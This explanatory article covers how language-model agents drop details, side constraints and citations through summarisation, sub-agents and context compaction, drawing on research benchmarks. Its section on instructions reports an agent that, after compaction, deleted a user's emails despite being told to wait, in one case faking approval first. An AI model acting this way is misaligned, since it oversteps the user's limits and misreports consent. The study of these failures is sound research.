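# How language-model agents lose details and compound errors in multi-step document work

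## How an agent works through documents in several steps

A language-model agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over many steps instead of answering once. Much of the work people give to agents involves documents. The agent looks for sources, reads them, takes notes, drafts a report and revises it when the user comments. Almost every step shortens or rewords a text, and the next step usually starts from the new version alone. If an early summary leaves out a qualification, everything built on that summary will lack it too, unless a later step goes back to the original document.

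### The model, its context and the harness

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able"). Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is as the next one. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, writes this as a function

p_θ : V^Fin → Δ(V)

where V is the vocabulary, V^Fin the set of finite token sequences, Δ(V) the set of probability distributions over the vocabulary, and θ the parameters that training adjusts. To produce a text, the model draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Its output therefore depends on the parameters and on the sequence so far. A private report that was not in the training data can influence the output only if its text, or something derived from its text, is in the sequence.

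That sequence has a maximum length, called the context window. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the window as a model's "working memory" and counts the model's own reply as part of it. The newest Claude models take one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. Older ones take 200,000, which the company equates with about 500 pages, so a million tokens would be roughly 2,500 pages. A long job can still fill the window, because every opened document, search result and reply adds to the sequence. A larger window only partly solves this, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

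The model itself retains nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the harness, which some papers call a scaffold, as the software around the model that turns a stateless text-completion engine into an agent with a goal and a memory. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) list what a harness controls, including which text goes into the model, which tools the model may call, where the system stores its working state, when it checks results and when it stops. Liu gives the common shorthand, agent = model + harness. Anthropic prefers "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, the model outputs a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file. The harness opens the file and appends its text to the context, and the model continues from there.

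Liu also defines a harness as a system for managing context. It aims to supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This is hard in document work because whoever shortens a text has to guess which details a later step will need, and that step may not have been planned yet.

An agent can also give part of its task to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own context window. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a sub-agent in Anthropic's software normally starts with its standing instructions, its tools and a prompt that the parent agent writes, but without the parent's conversation or tool results. The exception is a "fork", which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. Only the sub-agent's final message returns to the parent. Anthropic says a sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000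 to 2,000. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends sub-agents for jobs that require reading dozens of files, so that the parent receives the findings and keeps its own context window free.

### One job from request to revised report

Several companies now sell this kind of work as "deep research". *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a deep research agent as a system of one or more language models that searches the web on its own, analyses what it finds and writes a comprehensive report with citations. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users describe the outcome they want, choose sources if necessary, review a proposed plan and later receive a structured report with links. Several agents may carry out the steps between the plan and the report. LangChain's Open Deep Research, one of the systems that Chen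 and colleagues examine, has separate agents for research, summarising, compressing the findings and writing.

In an invented example, a town council asks an agent for a briefing on whether to repair or replace a footbridge, and tells it to mark every provisional figure as provisional. One of the documents is an 80-page feasibility study by an engineering firm. A sentence on page 31 reads: "The provisional estimate for replacing the bridge is 4.2 million, excluding maintenance."

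The lead agent passes the research to a sub-agent and copies the council's instruction into the prompt. The sub-agent requests the study, and the harness appends the text to its context, which now contains the sentence word for word. Details can be lost even at this step, because agents often load only part of a file. Anthropic describes agents that keep a list of file paths and retrieve passages with targeted queries, or with commands that show the first or last lines, without loading the full text. If the sub-agent had searched the study for "estimate" and read only the paragraphs around each match, it would have missed a table of maintenance costs ten pages later.

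Next the sub-agent condenses the 80-page study into a half-page note, which includes the line "Replacement: 4.2 million, provisional estimate (feasibility study, p. 31)". The note omits that the estimate excludes maintenance. The sub-agent could correct this, because the study is still in its context, but the note looks complete and gives it no reason to reread the page.

A dozen documents later the window is nearly full, and the harness compacts the working record, replacing it with a shorter version. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far, discards the current context and continues from the summary. The model summarises the prompt, notes, documents and tool results, and its entry for the bridge is "Replacement 4.2 million (feasibility study)".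 The summary leaves out the word "provisional" and the council's instruction to mark provisional figures. If the window fills again, the next summary will start from this one.

The study itself remains on disk, and some harnesses reload files after compaction. According to Anthropic, Claude Code, its agent for programmers, re-reads up to five files from the session, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. The feasibility study has about 32,000 tokens, at 400 a page, so the sub-agent would have to decide to open it again. The council's instruction exists only in the conversation, and Salle and colleagues point out that such a rule disappears when the summary omits it. Some systems, such as Anthropic's chat application, keep the full record alongside the summary. An agent with this kind of reversible memory can look up what the summary left out if something prompts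 it to.

When the sub-agent finishes, it turns the compacted record into a page of findings and sends this to the lead agent as its final message. One finding is "Replacing the bridge would cost 4.2 million", which no longer includes the reference to the study either. The lead agent never had the study or the notes in its context, so it cannot tell from the message whether the figure came from engineers, came from a newspaper or had no source. It still has the council's instruction in its own copy of the conversation, but it cannot apply that instruction because nothing in the message shows that the figure is provisional.

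The lead agent drafts the briefing from the request and the sub-agents' messages. The briefing needs citations, and another sub-agent has reported on the council's budget paper, which also discusses the bridge. The lead agent cites that paper for the cost: "Replacing the bridge will cost 4.2 million (council budget paper)." The wording has also changed from "would" to "will". The council receives the finished text with its references, but none of the messages behind it.

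The last step is revision. Chen and colleagues write the first report as r₁ = A(q), where A is the agent and q the user's question, and the second as

r₂ = A(q, r₁, f₁)

where f₁ is the user's feedback on the first. Each later version takes in the question and all earlier drafts and comments. The original sources and the research notes are not among the inputs in this notation, although the agent may search again. The output is a complete new report, so sentences that the feedback did not concern can change as well. An illustration in the paper shows a revision that does what the user asked and also removes earlier content that the user had not mentioned.

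In the invented case, the council asks how the costs of replacing and repairing the bridge compare over thirty years. The repair estimate is 4.9 million, including maintenance for the whole period. The revised briefing reads: "Over thirty years replacement costs 4.2 million and repair 4.9 million, so replacement is the cheaper option." That conclusion is false if the new bridge needs more than 0.7 million of maintenance in thirty years. None of the steps that led to it was inevitable, and two more words in the note would have recorded that the 4.2 million excludes maintenance.

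### Five kinds of error

An *omission* is content in the source that the output leaves out. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions about scholarly papers, separates omissions from incorrect content. Some of the omissions it describes are large, such as ignoring a section or a whole paper. Others are small, as when an answer correctly names four measurements that researchers made on a microphone but leaves out the calibration details.

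*Corruption* is content that is present but changed. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses the word for what happens to documents when people leave the editing to a model. *RITE* (2026), a paper on agents in online commerce, draws on an older classification of factual errors in summaries that separates errors of entity, attribute, number and time. In the bridge example, an agent would make an entity error by giving the cost of a different bridge, an attribute error by describing the cost as "including maintenance", a number error by giving it as 2.4 million, and a time error by putting this year's date on last year's estimate.

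Omission and corruption are less distinct than their definitions suggest. The sub-agent's first note leaves out two words from page 31 and changes nothing else, but a reader of the note will probably take 4.2 million for the full cost, which the study does not support. Classifying errors by their wording is simplest. By that rule, the note contains an omission, and the corruption first appears in the revised briefing, which presents the figure as a thirty-year cost.

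*Fabrication* is content with no basis in the source. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a record of failures in one working agent system, defines it by this lack of grounding, so invented content counts as fabrication even when it happens to be accurate. If the lead agent had found no repair estimate and had written "4.9 million" because that is a plausible price for repairing a bridge, the number would be a fabrication even if the engineers later arrived at the same figure.

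The remaining two kinds concern what accompanies the content. A *lost instruction* is a direction from the user that no longer reaches the step it should govern. Side constraints are most at risk. These are instructions about how the agent may do the task, and they apply to all later steps, like the council's rule on provisional figures. A *lost source* is a claim separated from the passage that supports it. The claim may still be correct, as 4.2 million is when it reaches the lead agent, but the next reader cannot check it, and a wrong source can easily replace the missing one. *When Errors Become Narratives* also reports that when its system added true information to the model's context without labelling its origin, the model attributed the information falsely. The budget paper in the council's briefing is the same sort of error.

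### Why such errors are silent

Software often fails explicitly. A file does not open, a search returns an error code, or a program stops, so the person or agent in charge knows that something is wrong. A silent failure produces output in the expected form and gives no warning. *RITE* uses this distinction to decide which errors to study, and nearly all the errors described above are silent.

Part of the reason is that the model produces probable continuations, and "Replacing the bridge would cost 4.2 million" is as fluent as the sentence on page 31. It is also shorter and sounds more certain, which many readers would consider an improvement. Nothing in a text marks where words were left out. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* describes experts' particular concern that someone who has not read a paper closely cannot know that an answer has skipped an important section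 of it.

The software around the model can also compound errors. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes an incident in which the call to the model failed during a weekly review job. A simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings, but the status file still recorded that a model had written it, so anyone who checked only that file would have missed the failure.

Finding a silent error requires comparing the output with the original. Tracing claims to their sources, automatic comparison and human review all do this, and each becomes harder once the link to the original is lost. A council officer who follows the briefing's citation for the 4.2 million will find the budget paper. But the words "provisional" and "excluding maintenance" are on page 31 of another document, which the briefing does not cite for that figure.

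## What summarising loses, once and then repeatedly

The sub-agent's note on the footbridge left out two words about maintenance. A more careful note could have included them, but only by leaving out something else. There are far more possible 80-page studies than possible half-page notes, which means that many different studies must lead to the same note.

### Why a shorter text must lose something

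Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, turn this into a short argument. Let C be the operation that shortens a history H. Because C loses information, there are pairs of histories for which

C(H₁) = C(H₂) although H₁ ≠ H₂

Two different documents can produce the same summary, and a model that has only the summary cannot reliably answer a question whose answer differs between them. For example, one feasibility study might estimate a replacement cost of 4.2 million excluding maintenance, and another 4.2 million including it. If both are summarised as "Replacement: 4.2 million, provisional estimate", no model, however capable, can tell from the note whether the figure includes maintenance.

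Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026), in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, state the limit in terms of information. Let X be the original text, Z the summary and A the answer to a later question. The mutual information I(A; X) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about A. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

This is the data processing inequality, which holds because the summariser works from X alone, so Z can add nothing about A for someone who already has X. The gap between the two sides equals I(A; X | Z), the information about the answer that a reader of the summary could still gain from the original. If a reader of the note considers "including maintenance" and "excluding maintenance" equally likely, they lack one bit, which the study supplies. For a different question, such as whether the estimate is provisional, the two sides are equal and the note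 is as useful as the study.

Petrov and colleagues work for xmemory, a company that sells structured memory for AI systems. They argue that summaries keep the main story but tend to drop exact values, rejected options, negations, units and dates. The list is plausible, but they argue for it rather than measure it.

How many errors a summary forces depends on its size. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower bound from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory:

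P_e ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log₂ M

Here P_e is the probability of a wrong answer, Q the question, Y the correct answer and M the number of possible answers. H(Y | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, before anyone consults the text, and B is the number of bits the summary can hold. The bound applies when B is smaller than the amount of information needed to answer the question.

A figure with 1,024 equally probable values has 10 bits of uncertainty. If the summary has only 4 bits available, the error probability is at least (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. Real summaries have much more room. A half-page note has about 200 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, each can carry up to 16 bits, for a total of up to 3,200 bits. If the summariser knows the question in advance, it can record the figure in a token or two, and the bound allows zero error.

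The bound matters when one note has to cover many possible questions. Suppose the study contains 800 independent figures of 10 bits each, and the council may ask about any of them. Information about independent figures adds up, so the note can hold on average at most 3,200 / 800 = 4 bits per figure, and at least half of the answers will be wrong. If the note recorded 320 figures exactly and dropped the rest, about 60% of the answers would be wrong. Ordinary prose holds far less, since many of its words are predictable and every figure needs a label. At ten tokens for each labelled figure, the note has room for 20 of the 800.

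Colaco and Lahjouji instead estimate the loss from not knowing the question as H(Q), the uncertainty about which question will come. This estimate is far too low for independent facts. With 800 equally probable questions, H(Q) is slightly under 10 bits. By their estimate, nearly all of the 3,200-bit budget would remain for whichever question arrives, and no errors would be forced.

Facts in real documents are usually related, so a document's gist takes few bits to record. Colaco and Lahjouji therefore expect tasks that need only the gist to still work when the document is heavily compressed. They also point out that a summary needs no space for facts the model learned in training, but this helps little with a private engineering report. A summary of such a report can give a correct general impression and still be useless for most questions about particular figures.

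### Errors measured in single summaries

Real summaries also contain errors that shortening a text does not require. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their scientific sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. The study looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion: turning a statement about a specific or quantified group into one about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), moving a past result into the present tense, or turning a finding into a recommendation. The briefing's change from "would cost" to "will cost" in the footbridge example is a similar small shift.

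Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked ChatGPT-4o to summarise the abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one. When they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 did. Across the models they tested with different prompts, the accuracy instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with the plain request. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models had the lowest rates, and their summaries of abstracts did not differ significantly from the originals. All the models shortened the same texts, so length alone cannot explain these differences.

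The study also included *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries, which experts had written for doctors. These did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they drew broad conclusions, whereas the models' summaries of the same articles had almost five times the experts' odds of a broad conclusion. The measure is strict because it counts a change of tense even when the broader claim is true. But the original is the right standard when someone has asked only for a summary. Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in the study in March 2025.

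News answers give a rougher indication. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) project, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about current affairs. According to the German broadcaster DW (2025), journalists assessed about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. The EBU's press release (2025) reported a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. The most common serious problem was missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, at 31%. In the full report by the EBU and BBC, Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other assistants had them in less than 25%. The assistants had to find and select their sources as well as condense them, so the 45% figure does not measure summarising errors alone. The sourcing figures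 do show how often an answer lacked a usable link to its source.

A case with a newer model shows how condensing can damage facts without making any sentence false. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) planted facts in a long series of artificial conversations. The user has a budgeting app, PennyTrack, which works with ZephyrBank. Someone called Alex has another app, CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. The researchers ran Mem0, a program that uses a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, to extract short facts from conversations. Mem0 stored the names of both apps and the sentence "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank," but nothing that connected ZephyrBank with PennyTrack.

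When the researchers asked which bank the user's own app worked with, the model wrongly answered StarlingBank. Giving the model the relevant stored items directly did not help, because the word "It" in them no longer had anything to refer to. With the original sentences in its context, the model answered correctly.

### Compaction repeats the summary

In a long job the harness compacts the record every time the context fills. In the form that Chai and colleagues describe, which coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use, the prompt asks for a handoff summary covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps. Systems differ in when they interrupt the work and in how much recent text they carry over verbatim beside the summary. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the successive stretches of new material, the summaries follow the rule

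Sₖ₊₁ = g(Sₖ, Dₖ₊₁)

where g is the summarising step. The first stretch can influence the third summary only through the second. By the data processing inequality, information about it can stay level or fall from one summary to the next, and it can rise only if the agent meets the material again. Each summary also has to cover a longer history than the one before, often in much the same space. In their survey of the field, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compression for LLM Agents*, add that such losses do not come to light where they occur, and that later steps treat the shortened record as fact.

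Colaco and Lahjouji predict that error will grow faster than linearly with the number of times an agent summarises its memory, but will stay flat if the agent can retrieve the originals. They tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary graphics card. The agent read a long document in pieces. The document contained twelve facts at different points, each a key and a value. In one version, the model periodically overwrote its memory with a summary. In the other, the system archived every piece and fetched the relevant one when a question arrived. At the end, the researchers asked for all twelve facts.

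Recall with the archive stayed near 0.95 at every compaction frequency. With summaries, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, or roughly four to seven facts out of twelve, and was lowest when the agent compacted most often.

The results do not support the prediction that loss grows faster than linearly. The summarising agent lost at least 44% of the facts at the lowest compaction frequency and 67% at the highest, so the loss grew by about half at most. If loss were merely proportional to the number of compactions, doubling them would have raised it from 44% to 88%. The prediction could hold only if the highest frequency produced no more than about one and a half times as many compactions as the lowest, which would be a very narrow range for such a test. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the loss as roughly half the facts at every frequency. This is consistent with the first compactions causing most of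 the loss and later ones having less left to remove.

Their conclusion that an archive does better "at equal budget" also depends on counting only the text in the context window, because the archive stores the entire document elsewhere. That is a reasonable way to count for an agent whose scarce resource is the window. The questions also suited retrieval, since each asked for a value by its key. And a model this small summarises much less well than those in commercial agents, so the recall figures are weak evidence about current products.

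### Fifty sessions with newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested stronger models over a longer history. Their benchmark, AgingBench, simulates an assistant that talks with the same user over 50 sessions, totalling about 122,000 tokens. The user states a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and similar facts about other people follow. The researchers ran up to 18 histories for each combination of model and memory system. A fact counts as lost if its value no longer appears anywhere in the memory after session 50. A simple rule checks this, so the result does not depend on another model's judgement.

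| How the system keeps its memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, with a search function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Notebook of separate notes, edited after each session | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| One summary, rewritten after each session | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Latest session verbatim, older ones in a summary | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

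Newer models made the notebook far more reliable but helped much less with summaries. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost more facts from its summaries than the older Haiku 4.5. Zhu and colleagues also replaced the model partway through some runs. When Haiku 5.5 took over the combination of verbatim session and summary from Haiku 4.5 at session 30, the share of stored facts that survived to the end was 64 percentage points lower than without the change.

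The conditions were severe. The summary was limited to about 2% of the history's word count, while the prompt for the notebook set no overall limit, so the two are not equal in length. The system also rewrote the summary after every session, although an agent with a 200,000-token window could have held the entire history without compacting it. GPT-6 Luna's loss of 56% over 50 sessions averages slightly less than 2% of the surviving facts per session, so a user who compared two successive summaries might well not notice it.

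The average does not show how individual facts disappear. In session 4 of one history, the user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, and never brings it up again. GPT-6 Luna recorded this in its summary and kept the line through repeated rewrites. The line was at word 136 of 340 (40% of the way through) after session 8, and at word 1,164 of 1,255 (93%) after session 30.

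Zhu and colleagues told the model to preserve every named product and every number, and to stay within the word limit. When a summary was more than 10% too long, the software had the model rewrite it once, and if the rewrite was still too long, the software cut off the end. The rewrite was still too long in each of sessions 31 to 35, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words each time. By session 35 the brand name VelvetEssence was missing from the memory. When asked about the brand, the model replied that there was no brand in the memory, and at session 45 it named a different one.

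This fact showed no visible damage for 26 sessions after the user mentioned it, and then a few blunt cuts probably removed it. Testing how well the model summarises would not have predicted the loss, because the loss depended on the line's position and a rule in the harness. The two instructions also conflicted, because a summary that keeps every name and number from a growing history will eventually exceed any fixed share of that history's length, unless the history contains few of them.

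### Sudden collapse

A rewrite can also erase most of a memory at once. In another run of the same benchmark, GPT-4o mini maintained the notebook. It first recorded VelvetEssence as the user's "preferred store". After that, the only note that mentioned cosmetics was about a neighbour's brand, and the model began to give that brand as its answer. After session 24, a single update deleted 86 notes and left 5.

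Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, call this kind of event "context collapse". They observed it in an agent that collects useful strategies while it works through tasks in simulated everyday apps. After each task, a language model rewrote the whole collection. At step 60 the collection contained 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the model had reduced the collection to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any collection.

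This is a single case, and the text was a collection of working advice rather than a summary of a document, but the procedure was much the same. Whenever a model rewrites the whole memory, it can lose or alter any part of it, including parts nobody meant to change. Zhang and colleagues argue that this risk comes with full rewriting in general, not just with the system they examined.

Instead of rewriting the memory, they store it as separate items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, a model proposes a few new or corrected items, and ordinary software merges them into the collection. All other items keep their exact wording. Another step compares items by meaning and removes duplicates, either after each update or only when the context window is full.

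The notebook in AgingBench works on a similar principle, which may explain part of its advantage with newer models. But it let the model delete any number of notes in one update, and GPT-4o mini did so. Separate items protect a memory only as far as the software limits what one update can remove. They also can't recover a detail that the model left out when it first wrote the item, such as the owner of a budgeting app.

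### Keeping the original

Reversible memory keeps the full record beside the summary, so an agent can fetch the passage that answers a question once the question arises, instead of relying on what a summariser chose to keep beforehand. In the footbridge example, an agent that needs a thirty-year comparison could search the study for "maintenance" and find the qualification on page 31.

Colaco and Lahjouji argue that a reversible memory can never do worse than an irreversible one with the same budget. They reason that the two can differ only on questions whose evidence the irreversible memory has discarded, and that the reversible memory does better on those. The argument depends on the system always finding the passage it needs.

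In AgingBench that assumption often fails. The system that stores the full history loses no facts, yet its accuracy on questions about them fell by 29 to 52 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50, depending on the model. As similar statements about other people accumulated, the search returned more of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues class this as an access failure, in which the information exists but does not reach the model. With GPT-6 Luna, accuracy after 50 sessions was 94% when the model had the whole history in its context, 87% with the notebook, 62% with a simple search over the full history, and 2% with the combination of verbatim session and tight summary.

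Accuracy also depends on how the request is worded. Zhu and colleagues rephrased some of their questions as tasks, for example asking for an email to "my current nutritionist" instead of asking who the nutritionist is, and accuracy fell across the systems they tested. For systems that search, most of the additional loss came from retrieval, because the request no longer specified what to look for. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and in only a minority did the system ask the user for the missing name.

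Questions about a whole record are even harder, because no single passage contains the answer. Zhu and colleagues asked how many times a detail, such as the user's workplace, had taken a new value in a history of 200 sessions. When GPT-6 Luna searched the archive, it answered correctly 69% of the time for details with six versions and never for details with twenty. With the entire history in its context, it scored 92% and 17%. Keeping the original is necessary for such questions, but it is far from enough. An agent would do better to keep a running count or to work through the record systematically with a program.

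Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, take the second approach. They keep the input outside the context window, as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that searches the input, divides it up and passes pieces to further model calls. One of their tests used questions about collections of 1,000 documents, with 6 to 11 million tokens in each collection. With GPT-5, the method answered 91.3% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $0.99 per question. An agent that repeatedly compacted what it had read answered 70.5% correctly, at $0.57 per question. That comparison favours the new method, because the much weaker GPT-5 nano did the compacting. With Qwen3-Coder in both systems, the new method scored 44.7% and the compacting agent 38.0%. The compacting agent also cost more in that case, $8.98 per question against $0.84, because it had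 to read and summarise everything.

Storing text costs little. The larger expense is reading it again, because a model has to process every retrieved token before it can use it. Chai and colleagues write the time for a lookup as

T = T_retrieve + T_prefill(N)

where N is the number of retrieved tokens and prefill is the processing of input before the model begins its reply. The model did this work once already, when the text first appeared. Their system, KVMEM, therefore saves the intermediate results of that processing in ordinary memory and on disk, and loads the relevant blocks when the agent needs them. These results take up far more space than the text. When the space runs out, the current version of KVMEM falls back on summarising the oldest material.

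Summarising also takes time, since a model must write each summary. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents*, avoid this step with a system called RECAP. It keeps the full text of the session and records how strongly the model drew on each part during earlier work. For each new request, RECAP selects parts that were important before or that share file names or other identifiers with the request, then adds the earlier passages they depend on. It can leave a passage out for one request and include it for the next. Yang and colleagues estimate that this takes about 95% less time than Codex's default summarising, including the time to reload the context after a pause.

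Selecting history this way still relies on predicting what the agent will need. Yang and colleagues examined 64 points in coding sessions where one request followed another. They measured how many of the identifiers in the next stretch of work appeared in the selected history, giving rare ones more weight. With a tenth of the history, selecting by past use and the new request together gave a median coverage of about 0.69, compared with 0.71 for a selection made with knowledge of what came next. Their method is therefore close to the best possible at that size, but it still left out a good part of what the next stretch involved. The agent can recover some of this if it notices the gap and searches.

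Whether the agent notices that something is missing depends on the summary it is working from. The sub-agent's first note, "Replacement: 4.2 million, provisional estimate (feasibility study, p. 31)", gives a later step the exact page but no hint that the page contains anything more. Adding "see p. 31 for what this covers" would take only a few words and would give the agent a reason to open the study before comparing costs.

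## Why task progress survives compaction and instructions often do not

In the footbridge example, compaction lost both a detail of the feasibility study and the council's instruction to mark provisional figures, and only the study was still on disk. Two studies from 2026 measured how often such instructions survive, and their results seem to conflict. *Lost in Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that shortened records kept 17% of the instructions on average. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in real coding sessions kept 81%.

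### An agent told to wait

Wang and colleagues count an instruction as a side constraint only if it is separate from the task and has no use after the session. A user might ask an agent to email Sarah and add "show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The agent emails Sarah once, but the added instruction applies to every later message.

Their inbox experiment recreates an incident from February 2026. Summer Yue, alignment director at Meta AI, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her email, apparently after her large inbox triggered compaction. In the experiment, a user asks an agent to review a simulated inbox of 460 emails and suggest what to delete, but adds "don't act until I tell you to". The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, and had a working delete tool. A script replied with phrases such as "Keep going" and never gave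 permission. The inbox came to about 157,000 tokens, and the harness compacted the context once, at 100,000. The researchers ran this 20 times and continued from each summary with five differently worded prompts, for 100 sessions in total.

The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, it deleted emails in 13. Both sets of sessions started from the same summaries and mailboxes, so the drop is good evidence that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions. The lack of deletions before compaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 100 sessions share 20 histories and none of them ran equally long without compaction.

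In one of the 13 failures, the agent wrote a sentence that resembled the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

### How often the shortened record keeps an instruction

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, CONPACT (COMPINT in an earlier version). They assembled 150 long records, 50 each of sessions in which an agent used tools, web research on a single question, and ordinary chats. Most had about 100,000 tokens. They wrote 15 side constraints about what the agent may do, what information it may pass on, how it must work, which of several valid options it should prefer, and what form its replies should take. In each trial, they inserted one constraint, once, into the first user message. A program or a model then shortened the record, and GPT-5.4 judged whether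 the result still contained the constraint. A human annotator who checked 50 cases agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

The table gives the share of constraints that survived.

| Method | Agent sessions | Research | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less informative tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
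| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The 17% is the plain average of these 24 figures, so it does not describe any particular system. The first two methods write no summary and kept almost nothing. The open-weight models averaged about 9% and GPT-5.4-mini about 50%, although GPT-5.4-mini was tested on longer records (220,000 tokens) and in fewer trials.

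The prompt also made a large difference. Anthropic's prompt calls for the state of the work, next steps and lessons learned. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a fixed section for the user's constraints and preferences. That section helped in the agent and research records but not in the chats, which each joined about 128 separate conversations. Adding a sentence to Anthropic's prompt requesting every lasting constraint raised retention in the chats from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3.

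Summaries kept constraints more often when they appeared near the end of the record. With gpt-oss and the Pi prompt, summaries of agent sessions kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. In records half as long, the figures were 59%, 70% and 81%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the record. The results are consistent with that explanation, because halving the record helped most with the constraints furthest from the request. The longer records also had to fit into summaries of nearly the same length, but that should have hurt constraints at every position.

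Repeating a constraint helped up to about ten mentions, and the benefit levelled off by around 30. Emphasis also helped. With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt, summaries of agent sessions kept 9% of constraints in plain wording, 19% of those that began "For the rest of this session", 22% of those that began "This is an important constraint", and 24% of those with both phrases. No method in this comparison kept more than 40% with any wording.

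### Stable scores and missing rules

Salle and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether compaction harms the work itself. They ran four commercial models in OpenCode, an open-source harness, on jobs that take hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding a program without its source code, and training a small language model further. They set compaction to start at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest.

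The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, barely changed with the compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom used enough context to trigger compaction.

The experiments are expensive, and the evidence is thin. It comes from three papers, two programs and six training tasks, with two runs per task and setting. The training results varied too much to support a conclusion. The study could have detected a collapse in the million-token models' scores but might have missed a modest decline.

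The first message in each program task contained three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the harness's prompt included an instruction to list constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Opus compacted less often, so later summaries came mostly from the other two models, which probably makes the loss within a single run look steeper than it was.

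Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with Claude Code. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge model checked whether the next summary included each one. The judge found 81% of them, while a judge model from another company found about 75%. Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements for features, such as showing a warning under a certain condition, but 36% of the instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change.

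### Comparing 17% with 81%

The two figures count different things. Wang and colleagues exclude the task from their definition of a side constraint, but more than a third of the 269 constraints describe features to build. The process instructions and limits on changes are closest to side constraints, and summaries kept about 64% of these instructions and limits.

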